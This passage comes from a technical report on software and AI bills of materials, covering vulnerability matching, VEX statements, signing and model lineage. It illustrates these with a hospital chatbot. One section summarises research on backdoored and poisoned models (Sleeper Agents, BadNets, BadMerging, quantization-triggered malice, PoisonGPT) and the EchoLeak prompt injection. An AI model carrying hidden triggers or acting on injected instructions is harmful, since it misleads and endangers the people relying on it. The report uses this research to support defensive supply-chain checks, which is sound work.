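A search by name misses a software library that a developer has copied and renamed. Renaming a model does not change its weights, and they usually still resemble the parent model's weights after light fine-tuning, merging or compression. If the hospital has the weight files for both models, it may therefore find an unlabelled parent model more easily than an SBOM tool finds an unlabelled library.

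The match is less exact, however. An engineer who recognises a copied file can often identify the version and look up its known flaws. Comparing weights shows that two models are closely related, but not what data or settings made them differ. Access is also harder, because the hospital can scan a program installed on its own computers but sees only a model's answers if the supplier runs it on a remote server.

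Among the components that SBOM tools miss, the closest equivalent to distillation is a replacement library that a programmer writes from scratch after studying how the original behaves. It is not a good one, because the new code would probably have its own bugs, whereas a distilled model can learn the teacher's errors by training on its outputs.

Hosting sites could make better use of these methods by checking the declared parent when a developer uploads a model. Testing one declared parent avoids the many false matches that searching a whole site produces. It is also cheap. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters would cost about $30 in computing, not counting downloads. Distillation needs a different fix. Hugging Face could add it as a fifth relation, which would at least give a start-up willing to name its writer model a searchable place to do so.

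## Using a record to find affected products

An SBOM helps a hospital only if a program can match its entries to the right vulnerability reports. Current programs miss some real flaws and raise many false alarms. In one sample that researchers checked by hand, 104 of 113 alerts were false, mostly because the software never used the flawed code. Finding affected products is harder with AI models because existing registries of AI problems are not built for this kind of lookup, and because a derived model may or may not inherit a defect from the models and data used to build it.

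### How a scanner matches a component to a CVE

To check unpackit, a scanner takes the name and version from its PURL, `pkg:pypi/unpackit@3.0.1`, and looks for CVEs whose affected range includes that version.

The lookup fails if the SBOM and the database use different names for the same product. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, identifies products by CPE. Unpackit's CPE might begin `cpe:2.3:a:smallfiles:unpackit:3.0.1`, where "smallfiles" is the vendor. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues, 2025) explains that people choose the official CPE names by hand, so an SBOM tool can easily get one wrong. A tool can generate a PURL automatically, but only for software that a package manager distributes. The date library that an engineer pasted into ward-chat has no obvious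 PURL.

The two naming schemes are becoming easier to connect. Since October 2025, the CVE Program has allowed CVE records to include PURLs. In June 2026, GCVE (2026), a project that publishes vulnerability data, introduced a public catalogue linking PURLs to CPE names.

Meanwhile, the NVD has stopped trying to add product names to every CVE. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would add severity scores and product lists only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The other CVEs stay in the database, but a scanner that relies on the NVD's product lists may be unable to match them to products. NIST has always given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which limits the damage.

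### Mismatched names

Different tools can give the same operating-system package different names. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) compared tools from six vendors on Debian and Alpine Linux container images. The six vendors' tools produced six different package URLs (PURLs) for one Debian package, and none of the tools fully followed the PURL specification.

One cause is that Debian builds several packages from the same source code. The package "passwd", for example, comes from source code called "shadow". Scanners rely heavily on the source name to find vulnerabilities, so they can miss some when that name is wrong. Amazon's tool listed "libelf1" as the source of a package that comes from "elfutils".

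The 20 most popular Debian images in the study contained 261 known vulnerabilities:

| Vendor | Vulnerabilities found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchore | 261 | 0 | 2 |
| Google | 261 | 0 | 2 |
| Trivy | 261 | 0 | 2 |
| Docker | 198 | 63 | 9 |
| Amazon | 63 | 198 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 11 | 250 | 0 |

A "false alarm" here means that Debian's own security records do not list the package as vulnerable. The researchers did not check whether each image ever ran the flawed code. On Alpine images, no vendor found more than 19 of 78 vulnerabilities, partly because the reference list included possibly vulnerable packages that nobody had yet tested.

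Results were worse when one tool read an SBOM that another had made. Many combinations of tools found no vulnerabilities. Trivy, for instance, finds nothing unless the SBOM has a special entry naming the operating system. A hospital that scans a supplier's SBOM with a different tool could therefore get a clean report for a vulnerable product. Bufalino and colleagues wrote a program that translates SBOMs between the tools' conventions.

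An earlier thesis, *Using Software Bill of Materials for Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, 2024), found the same kind of problem in 2,313 Docker images. The reported vulnerabilities changed with both the tool that made the SBOM and its file format.

### Misread versions

Even with the right name, a scanner can misjudge the version. Suppose the fix for unpackit is in version 3.0.2:

| Version in the SBOM | What can go wrong | Result |
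|---|---|---|
| 3.0.10 | A program that compares versions as text puts 3.0.10 before 3.0.2 | False alarm |
| 3.0.2-rc1 | Tools disagree on whether the range includes trial versions | Miss or false alarm |
| 3.0.1-1+deb12u1 | Debian may have added the fix while keeping the number 3.0.1 | False alarm |
| None | The tool skips the component or assumes that every version matches | Miss or false alarm |

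Rosso and colleagues tested seven scanners on 16 specially written SBOMs. When a PURL had no version, three scanners reported the vulnerability, while Dependency-Track and Snyk's scanner skipped it without a warning. When a component had no identifier, one scanner still found the vulnerability, two warned that they had not checked the component, and four gave no warning. One commercial service displayed components that it had not checked. Some developers updated their scanners after the researchers reported these problems.

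*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) gave five tools and services the same component names and versions, so incomplete SBOMs could not explain the vulnerabilities they missed. The reference list of 1,000 entries came from Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV), a public database. The tools found between 61% and 96% of the entries. Dependency-Track found every Java and JavaScript entry but only 69% of the Python entries.

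These rates measure agreement with OSV, so tools that draw on similar data have an advantage. OSV also has errors and gaps, so some findings counted as false may have been real.

### False alarms from unused code

Zhou and Dacier ran two popular scanners, Grype and Trivy, on the accurate SBOMs they had made from lock files. Each scanner reported about 5,600 vulnerabilities across nearly 500 of the study's 2,414 repositories.

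Checking an alert by hand takes a long time, so the researchers examined 16 projects, four each in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby. In each language they chose three with a typical number of alerts and one at random. The scanners had raised 113 alerts for these projects. After reading the code, the researchers confirmed nine and classed the other 104 as false alarms, which gives the paper's headline rate of 92.0%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 97.5%.)

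In most of the false alarms, the project did contain the affected version of the library but never used the flawed part. One project set off ten alerts by including activesupport 3.0.1, a large Ruby library. Nearly all involved attacks through web requests, and the project never loaded the code that handles those requests.

The researchers then applied function-call analysis, which traces the functions that a program actually uses and drops any alert about a function it never calls. This left 42 alerts, including all nine real ones. The paper says the analysis removed 61.9% of the false alarms, but its own counts imply 68% (71 of 104). The difference matters little in practice:

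| Per 100 alerts | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| After filtering, at the stated 61.9% | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| After filtering, from the paper's counts | 8 | 29 | 37 |

A security team would find the same eight problems with less than half the work, although about four in five of the remaining alerts would still be false.

The 92% figure is not a reliable estimate for software in general. Two of the 16 projects accounted for seven of the nine confirmed vulnerabilities, and twelve had none, so a different sample could have given a noticeably different rate. The method can also overlook code that a program loads only while running. A function that ward-chat doesn't use today may be in use after the next update, so someone has to repeat the analysis for each version.

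Automating the analysis requires a database that lists the flawed functions in a form programs can read. The database for the Go language does this, and an automatic check cut alerts from 121 to 31 across 12 Go projects. This is a 74.4% reduction in alerts, though Zhou and Dacier describe it as a reduction in false positives. Most other databases mention the functions only in prose, if at all.

### Missing links in the dependency graph

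A scanner could use a filter that takes less work, ignoring a flawed library if the SBOM shows no chain of dependencies leading to it. This is dangerous because many SBOMs leave the links out. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) examined 77,092 SBOMs from public code repositories and found that 61.7% either had no section for dependency links or left most components unconnected. Nearly half the files came from one automated project, but the share was still 53.7% without them.

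In a typical SBOM with mostly unconnected components, a scanner that filters out components with no recorded dependency path would discard about 96% of the list. In a small trial with 18 SBOMs, this filter hid 5 of 14 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit, including the Log4j flaw. Zięba-Kozarzewski recommends treating a missing path as "unknown". Lineage searches need to treat a missing parent the same way, because only about a quarter of the models on Hugging Face declare one.

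### The number of alerts to sort

False alarms become a bigger burden as the number of vulnerabilities grows, and NIST received nearly one-third more CVE submissions in the first three months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

If a hospital's products set off 2,000 alerts and only 8% were real, as in the hand-checked sample, its staff would have to find 160 real problems among 1,840 false alarms. They can reasonably start with the flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which CISA lists in a public catalogue. But they can't ignore the rest, because attackers may start using any of them later, and the hospital could be the first one attacked.

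### VEX statements and why suppliers hesitate

The hospital usually can't run function-call analysis on ward-chat because it doesn't have the source code. The supplier can run it once and publish the answer for every customer in a VEX statement. The main fields, according to *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025), identify the product, the vulnerability and the status. For unpackit, the supplier might write:

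- Product: ward-chat 2.4.0
- Vulnerability: the CVE for unpackit
- Status: not affected
- Justification: ward-chat never runs the flawed code

The last line can take a lot of work to establish. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents judge such cases, uses four kinds of justification for "not affected". To conclude that a product does not contain the flawed part of a library, for example, an assessor has to inspect every manifest and lock file and any copied or automatically generated source code.

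Zhou and Dacier object that VEX doesn't solve the problem of false alarms but only moves the work from customers to producers. This is true, but moving the work can greatly reduce the total. If 200 hospitals each spent three hours on the unpackit alert, they would spend 600 hours in total, while the supplier might settle the question in ten. However, the supplier would do that work while the hospitals got most of the benefit.

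*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), which reports a meeting on government software supply chains, says adoption of VEX has stayed low and companies produce the statements only when a customer tells them to. Participants also brought up the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case accusing the software company SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security. A supplier could reasonably worry that customers or regulators will use a mistaken "not affected" statement against it, a risk it avoids by not issuing one.

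Customers also have doubts. At a similar meeting a year earlier, reported in *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025), participants pointed out that the large companies leading the production of VEX statements benefit from declaring their own products unaffected. One participant suggested audits, and several wanted more openness about statements that had turned out to be wrong. A public record of those errors would help buyers judge which suppliers to believe.

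Volunteer developers have less to gain from VEX than commercial suppliers do. The trial that offered VEX files to 40 open-source projects ran for 60 days, according to SESAM's *First project publication at FSE25*. Some maintainers thought VEX was redundant because scanners already report vulnerabilities. This misses the main point of VEX, which is that it can explain why a flawed library reported by a scanner does no harm. Evidence of support is thin. In *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description*, one respondent strongly agreed that the added information was beneficial and two partly agreed. The paper also notes that the Cyber Resilience Act does not require VEX.

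A supplier's VEX statements may also go unused at the hospital. Of the seven scanners that Rosso and colleagues tested, only Dependency-Track used a CycloneDX VEX statement to suppress an alert, and only after a user started that step manually.

### What would count as a vulnerability in a model

A CVE ties one flaw to a named product and a range of versions, and usually there is a fixed version to install. Defects in models vary more, and each kind calls for a different search:

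| Defect | Where it starts | What to search for | How to confirm it in a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or poisoned dataset | A version of the dataset | Models trained on it, and their descendants | Ask questions that would expose the error |
| Hidden backdoor | A model's weights or training data | Descendants of that model or dataset | Try the trigger, if anyone knows it |
| Withdrawn licence | The terms of a model or dataset | Everything made from it | Read the terms, since no test of the model can help |
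| Dangerous trait | A model's behaviour | Descendants, including distilled models | Test for the trait |

A poisoned dataset is one that somebody has deliberately altered to change what a model learns. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The error in the patient dialogues belongs in the first row, though nobody planted it.

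The entry for a withdrawn licence is the least like a CVE because it raises a legal question rather than a technical one. Many licences do not let the owner take back permission from people who already have a copy, so ward-chat's supplier might still be allowed to use the model.

### Registries of model and dataset defects

Several public registries cover parts of this ground:

| Registry | What an entry describes | Use in a lineage search |
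|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a software product or service, including AI products | Finds flawed software around a model, but rarely a defect learned in training |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A failure of a particular model, dataset or system | Can name a faulty ancestor, but someone must still find its descendants |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies | Explains an attack, but does not list affected models |
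| AI Incident Database | A reported harm from an AI system in use | May reveal a problem without identifying the model behind it |

The CVE system does cover some problems that involve a model's behaviour. CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, let an attacker's email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. The entry applies to Microsoft's service, where Microsoft could fix the flaw. It does not list other products that use the same model.

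PoisonGPT, a case study in ATLAS, is closer to the hospital's problem. In 2023, the start-up Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J to give a false answer about the first Moon landing, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that looked like the original developer's. The case study describes how the attack worked, but a hospital could not use it to check whether the model in ward-chat descends from the edited file. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, but a file without any can still contain a model that gives wrong answers.

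A useful entry for the patient dialogues would give the dataset's name, version and hash, list the models known to descend from it, and point to a corrected version. It should also include test questions about painkillers, with the right answers, because ancestry alone does not show whether a model still has the error.

### Whether a derived model keeps the defect

A defect in a software component or a base model may not affect every product built on it. For software, an engineer can often check by tracing whether the product calls the faulty function. No comparable method can reliably find an error, such as a false claim about painkillers, in a model's weights, so most of the evidence on inherited defects comes from experiments in which researchers planted a defect and then changed the model.

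Some backdoors survive further training. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted one in a network that recognised American traffic signs, then retrained part of the network on Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy still fell by an average of 25% when the trigger was present. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

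Both groups created their backdoors deliberately, so these results show that inheritance can happen, but not how often an accidental error survives. The wrong painkiller interval might be easier to remove, because correct medical text in later training would contradict it directly. Later training doesn't correct a backdoor in this way if the training data never contains the trigger.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Here's a Free Lunch* that merging a backdoored model with other models made the backdoor much less effective. But *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors built to survive a merge. Merging therefore gives some protection against accidental defects but not against a capable attacker.

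Compression can even bring out a defect that the parent model did not show. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues made models that behaved normally at full precision but maliciously after quantization. So even if the hobbyist's merged model passed a test, the compressed copy inside ward-chat could still be defective.

In distillation, what passes from one model to the other depends partly on whether they share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained student models on number sequences written by a teacher model with a particular trait. The students picked up the trait when they had the same base model as the teacher, but not when they had a different one. A hidden trait is therefore less likely than the painkiller error to have passed from the writer model to the conversation model. A record that names both base models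 would help an investigator decide which kind of defect to look for.

Harmful data can pass safety screening, so models trained on a dataset that passed still need their own safety tests.

### What a lineage match justifies

If the hospital traces ward-chat's model back to the faulty dialogues, it has good reason to test the chatbot but not enough evidence to call it defective. Suppose 100 products descend from the dialogues and 30 of them repeat the error. Permanently withdrawing all 100 would remove 70 sound products, while ignoring the link would leave patients using the 30 faulty ones.

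For a known error, the hospital can work out how many questions to ask. If the chatbot gives the wrong interval in 5% of relevant answers, the chance that 60 independent questions will reveal at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

An error rate of 5% would be far too high for advice about painkillers. The hospital would need about 600 questions to have the same chance of catching a rate of 0.5%. It could switch off the chatbot's answers about medicines until it had finished testing.

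A backdoor with an unknown trigger is much harder to test for, because the chatbot may answer thousands of ordinary questions correctly. If the ancestor definitely had such a backdoor, replacing the model may make more sense than trying to prove that this copy is safe. A match can also be enough to justify action without any test when the objection is to using the material at all, as could be the case with a withdrawn licence or illegal images like those in LAION-5B.

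If ward-chat passes, its supplier could publish the result in something like a VEX statement, with the model's hash, the questions and the answers. Other hospitals could then check the result by putting the same questions to their own copies. When a supplier says that its program never calls a flawed function, hospitals usually have to take its word for it.

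## Keeping records current and tied to the right version

Even if a supplier writes an accurate SBOM, its customers may have the wrong one a month later. Hashes and signatures can show that a record belongs to a particular file and hasn't been altered, but the SBOM tools that researchers tested did not sign records by default or require signatures when reading them. Some AI developers now sign their models, but those signatures don't cover the compressed copies that many people run, and they can't show users when the owner of a hosted model has changed it without changing its name.

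### Three ways to hold the wrong record

Suppose the hospital has an SBOM for ward-chat 2.4.0 that lists unpackit 3.0.1.

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The product changed and the record did not | The supplier ships ward-chat 2.4.1 without a new SBOM | The product's version differs from the one in the SBOM |
| The author corrected the record, but the hospital kept the old copy | The supplier adds the pasted date library to the SBOM for 2.4.0 | The supplier has an SBOM with a higher version number |
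| The record describes another file, or somebody altered it | The SBOM comes from a test build, or somebody changed 3.0.1 to 3.0.2 | A hash doesn't match, or a signature check fails |

The 2026 minimum elements include a field or practice for each case. For example, CISA wants a corrected SBOM to have a new version number of its own, so the SBOM for ward-chat 2.4.0 might go from version 1.0 to 1.1. That number helps only if the hospital looks for a newer SBOM, which it may never do if the first one arrived with the installation files.

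### How far SBOMs fall behind

Practitioners have complained about outdated SBOMs for years. In 2023, Xia and colleagues concluded from interviews and a survey that SBOM generation was "belated and not dynamic". The literature review by O'Donoghue and colleagues cites a study in which people who work with SBOMs described maintaining them as a lot of effort for little reward. The review adds that many generation tools lack features for keeping an SBOM consistent with the software.

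These are opinions, and measurements are scarce. *Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) describes 78,612 different SBOM files collected from an archive of public code, and records when each first appeared and how many commits (saved states of a project) contained it. One SBOM for a Go program, dating from May 2022, appeared unchanged in 52 commits. Its owners may have neglected it, or the program's components may not have changed. The paper does not report how often developers revise their SBOMs, though its data would help someone find out.

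Even then, the answer might not apply to commercial suppliers. Zięba-Kozarzewski studied the same collection and found that half of it entered the archive in ten bulk additions. Nearly half of the collection came from one automated project in 2022. Probably nobody intended to maintain most of those files.

The 620 SBOMs that Novikov and colleagues studied are more relevant because developers made them for security or compliance. Only 97, or 16%, used the newest version of their file format. This is weak evidence that the rest were old, since a current tool may still write an older version.

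Xiao, Kirat and colleagues compared 25,882 Java SBOMs with the program files they were meant to describe. Of these SBOMs, 7,907 (31%) left out direct dependencies, and about 5% of the missing dependencies were vulnerable. Some of these SBOMs may have been out of date and others incomplete from the start, but the hospital would miss the same flaws either way.

### The trial with 40 projects

*Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* reports a trial that offered VEX files to 40 projects through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or reject. After 60 days, owners had accepted two of the pull requests, rejected ten and not reviewed the other 28. In an earlier pilot with five other projects, two had accepted and three had not responded.

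According to the paper's summary, in most cases owners did not accept the VEX files directly because the files required continuous updates. The counts don't support a claim that strong, because 28 of the 38 projects that did not accept the file never reviewed it. Among the maintainers who did comment, some were willing to use VEX only if software updated it automatically, for example whenever the project generated a new SBOM. Others already used a vulnerability scanner or wanted to wait for a settled standard. The paper gives no count for each reason.

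The maintainers' worry about outdated files is reasonable. A VEX file for ward-chat 2.4.0 can become outdated even if the supplier never changes the product, because researchers keep finding new flaws in old components. A correct list of the components in 2.4.0, however, stays correct for that release.

The same is true of a model's lineage. The parents of a given weights file never change, although people may later discover an error in the record or a defect in one of the parents. A record of how a model came to exist can therefore be permanent, but a record of its known problems needs continual updating.

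### What hashes, signatures and attestations establish

Suppose the hospital wants to be sure that it has the right SBOM for its copy of ward-chat. It could:

1. Check the signature on the SBOM, using the supplier's public key.
2. Compute the hash of its ward-chat file and compare it with the hash in the SBOM.
3. Ask the supplier whether a newer SBOM exists for that release.
4. Look for a build attestation, a signed statement of how the supplier's build system produced the file, and check that it gives the same hash.

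The first check alone would accept a genuine SBOM for the wrong release.

Developers who signed files used to have to keep a secret key safe for years. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a free signing system, removes this burden. A developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where anyone can later check who signed the file.

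SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the main framework for build attestations. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA attestation records the build system's identity, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies that went into the product.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Which release the author meant | Whether the hospital's file is that release |
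| Hash | That the record and the file match exactly | Who made either of them |
| Signature | Who signed the record, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the record is true or complete |
| Build attestation | Which inputs and instructions the build system reported using | Whether the inputs were safe, and how the file reached the hospital |

### SBOM tools without integrity checks

*Supply Chain Insecurity* (Özkan, Zou and Singelée, 2024) found that common SBOM tools made little use of these protections. None of the generation tools it examined signed its output by default. Syft and the tools for Python and PHP also left out component hashes.

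The researchers also tested four programs that read SBOMs, including Dependency-Track and Grype, and found them no stricter. None required a signature or compared the hashes in an SBOM with the actual components. When the researchers changed version numbers in an SBOM, the programs accepted the false versions and gave wrong vulnerability reports. Even if an SBOM were properly signed, a hospital using one of these programs could gain nothing from the signature.

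Requiring signatures would stop someone from altering an SBOM on its way to the hospital, but it would not stop a dishonest employee of the supplier. For six of the eight programming languages in the study, an insider could feed false information to the generation tool, and the supplier would then sign the false SBOM in good faith. CISA also treats accuracy and completeness as separate from the signature, and suggests analysing the finished program to look for unlisted components.

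The two exceptions were the tools for Rust and for Java projects built with Maven, where the file that lists a library's version also controls which version the build system downloads. If an insider falsely listed the corrected version of a vulnerable library, the build system would install that corrected version. AI developers could copy this arrangement. If a merging program read the names and hashes of both parent models from the lineage record and rejected any other files, the record would be very unlikely to stop matching the model.

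Özkan and colleagues propose comparing each component's hash with the one in a public package index, and they built a working version for Python. A practical drawback is that Python's installer normally discards the original package after unpacking it, so the supplier has to keep a copy for the comparison.

### Signed models and unsigned copies

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a model-signing format that the Open Source Security Foundation has published. The developer hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue this way. Checking the signatures when a server downloads a model is still mostly manual, although an add-on that Red Hat distributes can do it automatically.

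If the laboratory signs its base model, the hospital can't use that signature to check ward-chat's compressed model, which is a different file. The user who compressed the model could sign the new file, but that signature would show only who published it. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who had tampered with the model could sign it just as validly.

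A better check is to repeat the compression and see whether the result has the same hash. Debian, a large free operating system, has made the equivalent check possible for over 96% of its packages in one recent release. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. All lacked details of the software environment, for which GGUF has no field. Only 19 named the release of the compression program on their model cards.

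These details matter because the compression program chooses how to round weights by solving many small numerical problems. Different processors and compilers can give slightly different answers, and a difference of even one digit changes the hash.

The missing information can sometimes be worked out. For four of the repositories, the researchers first tried to recreate the published files from the model card alone, and none of the standard four-bit files matched. When they added a compiler setting and, for some models, the publisher's exact recipe for compressing each part, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Using one particular compiler setting everywhere gave identical results on all the machines tested and made the model only 0.06% worse on a standard measure of text prediction. So the main obstacle is probably that publishers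 don't record enough, which would be fairly easy to fix.

Accepting a file that is merely close to the expected result is risky. In the researchers' tests, random changes to up to 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million weights in a 7-billion-weight model, could pass as ordinary differences between machines. Their statistical test also missed a carefully targeted change.

Even an exact match shows only that someone compressed the model faithfully, so it would not catch models like those Egashira and colleagues built to turn malicious only after quantization.

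### Signed records of training steps

To cover the whole lineage, each developer would have to sign a statement of what went into a step and what came out. Writing hashes as letters, the records behind the hospital chatbot might look like this:

| Signed by | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Base model (A), patient dialogues (B) | Conversation model (C) |
| Hobbyist | Conversation model (C), medical model (D) | Merged model (E) |
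| User who compressed the model | Merged model (E) | Compressed model (F) |

The hospital hashes its own model file, gets F, and follows the records back to B. If the hobbyist had used a later version of the conversation model, the hash in the second row would not be C, and the hospital would see that the records don't connect.

TAIBOM applies this principle by using hashes to link its signed records. Safronov and colleagues argue that ordinary SBOM formats can describe datasets, code and weights but can't show that they stayed unchanged. They also caution that "trusted" in their system does not mean secure. Their evaluation compares TAIBOM's features with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards. This comparison is useful for designers but doesn't show how well TAIBOM works in practice.

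A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, addresses some of the same issues. It would record the hashes of the original model, the compressed model and the compression program, along with the error permitted in each layer. Liu and Tsai object that a program's hash identifies the program but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one. A targeted change could also stay within the permitted error. None of the specifications they examined requires a record of the calibration data, the sample statistics that some compression programs use to decide which weights matter most.

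The first row of the table is the hardest to verify. Anyone with the right files and settings can repeat a compression, and probably a merge, since both are arithmetic on existing weights. Repeating the start-up's training exactly would be harder and would require the dialogues, which the start-up never published. If the start-up signed a record naming the wrong file of dialogues, the hospital would have no practical way to notice.

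### What the checks cost

Hashing a large model takes a noticeable amount of time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, on an ordinary processor. If each weight takes up four bytes, that is about 6.4 gigabytes. A 7-billion-weight model compressed to four bits is about 3.5 gigabytes, so at the same speed it would take

26 × 3.5 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 14 seconds

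The hospital would hardly notice this delay if it loaded the chatbot once a day, but a company that constantly loads models onto new servers would. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to graphics processors, which already run the models, and made it up to 269 times faster for models and 180 times faster for datasets.

Their system can also use a kind of hash suited to changing datasets. It hashes each item separately, adds the results and keeps only a fixed number of final digits. Suppose three dialogues have the hashes 412, 735 and 268, and the system keeps the last three digits (real hashes are far longer). The sum is 1,415, so the dataset's hash is 415. If the start-up deletes the second dialogue, it subtracts 735 and gets −320, which wraps around to 680, the sum of the two remaining hashes. To correct 300 of its 50,000 dialogues, the start-up would need to process only the old and new versions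 of those 300.

Computing time is therefore unlikely to hold signing back. Developers have to publish the information, and the programs that load models have to reject files that fail the check.

### A hosted model that changes behind its name

Suppose ward-chat's supplier stops using the downloaded model and sends patients' questions to a model called care-model, which an AI company runs on its own servers. The hospital tests the chatbot on 5 March with 600 questions about painkillers, and it passes. On 12 March the AI company retrains care-model and keeps the name. Ward-chat's own code hasn't changed, so its supplier has no new release to prompt a new SBOM. The old SBOM still correctly lists care-model, but the name doesn't show which version is running. The test result applies to a version that no longer answers patients, and the hospital has no weights file to hash to detect the change.

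CISA acknowledges that cloud software in general changes so often that sending an SBOM each time could overwhelm both the producer and the customer. It notes that cloud operators usually specify precisely what they deploy, which may make the job easier, and that a service could offer snapshots of its components through an API, which lets one program request data from another. But it doesn't say how often to take these snapshots or whether cloud software needs extra SBOM fields.

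A daily snapshot of care-model could miss a change that lasted a few hours. The AI company would do better to attach an identifier to every answer for the exact version that produced it. The identifier should cover more than the weights, because compressing the model further or rewriting its standing instructions can also change its behaviour. The software in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* works similarly, linking hashes of its outputs to a record of the run.

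Such identifiers would save a lot of work after a defect was found. Suppose the chatbot answers 200 questions a day, and the AI company finds that the version in use from 12 to 20 March gave wrong painkiller intervals. With identifiers, the hospital would have to review 1,800 answers from those nine days. If it knew only that the fault occurred some time in March, it would have to review 6,200.

The hospital would still rely on the AI company to report the right identifier. Some processors can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, and Liu and Tsai mention this as a separate way to tie a model to its origins. The company would have to install these processors and make the statements available.

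Without that, the hospital can repeat a fixed set of questions every day and watch for changes. The wording of the answers will vary anyway, so the hospital should compare how often they are correct. This would catch a large change in advice about painkillers but could easily miss a change in something the hospital never asks about.

### A file for each release or a record to query

Suppliers can publish a separate SBOM with each release or run a service that customers query when they need the information, and CISA accepts both. The Java developers whose SBOMs Gamage and colleagues collected from Maven Central took the first approach.

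| | File for each release | Record to query |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the installed product | Yes, if its hash is right | Only if the service keeps records for old releases |
| Receives corrections | Only if the holder fetches a new copy | Immediately |
| Works if the supplier closes | Yes | No, unless somebody else keeps a copy |
| Suits frequent changes | Poorly | Well |

Lists that a service generates on request may also be more complete. Zięba-Kozarzewski notes that in another study, all 10,000 SBOMs that GitHub generated on request included dependency relationships, while more than half of the files in the public-code collection had no dependency section. The comparison favors the generated lists, because the GitHub study chose popular, active projects. A list generated from today's code may also not match the software the hospital installed in March.

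Queries have a clearer advantage when a correction has to pass through a chain of models. Suppose the start-up admits that the writer model produced its dialogues. The hobbyist, the user who compressed the model, ward-chat's supplier and the hospital have each copied the old description from the previous party. If each checks for changes once a month, on unrelated dates, each step adds half a month on average, so the correction takes about two months to reach the hospital and could take nearly four. If the hospital's record instead linked to the start-up's entry, a monthly check would find the correction after half a month on average.

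Developers should use both. Each would publish a signed file that lists the hashes of a model and its inputs, and keep corrections and known defects in a separate record that anyone can look up by those hashes. Safronov and colleagues also want AI bills of materials to accommodate changes without having to be regenerated often. The separate record should keep its old entries so that the hospital can later show what was listed on the day it decided to keep using the chatbot.

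## Whether buyers receive and use the records

Most organisations that buy commercial software rarely or never receive an SBOM for it, and those that do often have no clear use for it. There is even less evidence that people use such records for AI models. Popular models tend to have longer documentation pages, but the available studies don't show that people change their plans because of what they find in a model's ancestry. Rules about who may see a record also matter, because the details the hospital most needs are often the ones a developer most wants to keep private.

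### ENISA's survey

The best recent figures come from *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a survey by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It received 334 responses at the end of 2025, two years before the Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM requirement takes effect.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| How often makers of commercial software supply SBOMs | Never 39%, rarely 39%, always 2% |
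| Gap between producing SBOMs and using them | Moderate 44%, significant 23%, fully closed 7% |
| Teams that mainly use SBOMs | Security 34%, development 34%, legal and compliance 15%, procurement 5% |
| SBOMs as a mandatory term in supplier contracts | 10% |
| Difficulty of making SBOMs highly complete | 62% chose one of the two highest ratings |
| Share of suppliers that meet the buyer's SBOM requirements | A quarter or less, according to 45%; three-quarters or more, according to 2% |

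Buyers also get less detail than they want. Full-depth SBOMs were what 24% of respondents said they needed, but only 14% received them.

More than 65% of the respondents came from organisations with over 250 employees, and more than 80% came from companies the Act directly affects. People who know nothing about SBOMs were probably less likely to answer. A small hospital, with less bargaining power than a large manufacturer, may well receive even fewer SBOMs than these figures suggest.

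The answers are also self-reported, and ENISA did not inspect anyone's SBOMs. An engineer who answers "never" may not know that the purchasing office has SBOMs, and most respondents did not know whether or how their organisation used them. The 5% for procurement may be a little low. The figures for the four teams add up to only 88%, which suggests that people named one main team, so a purchasing office that occasionally looks at an SBOM would not be counted.

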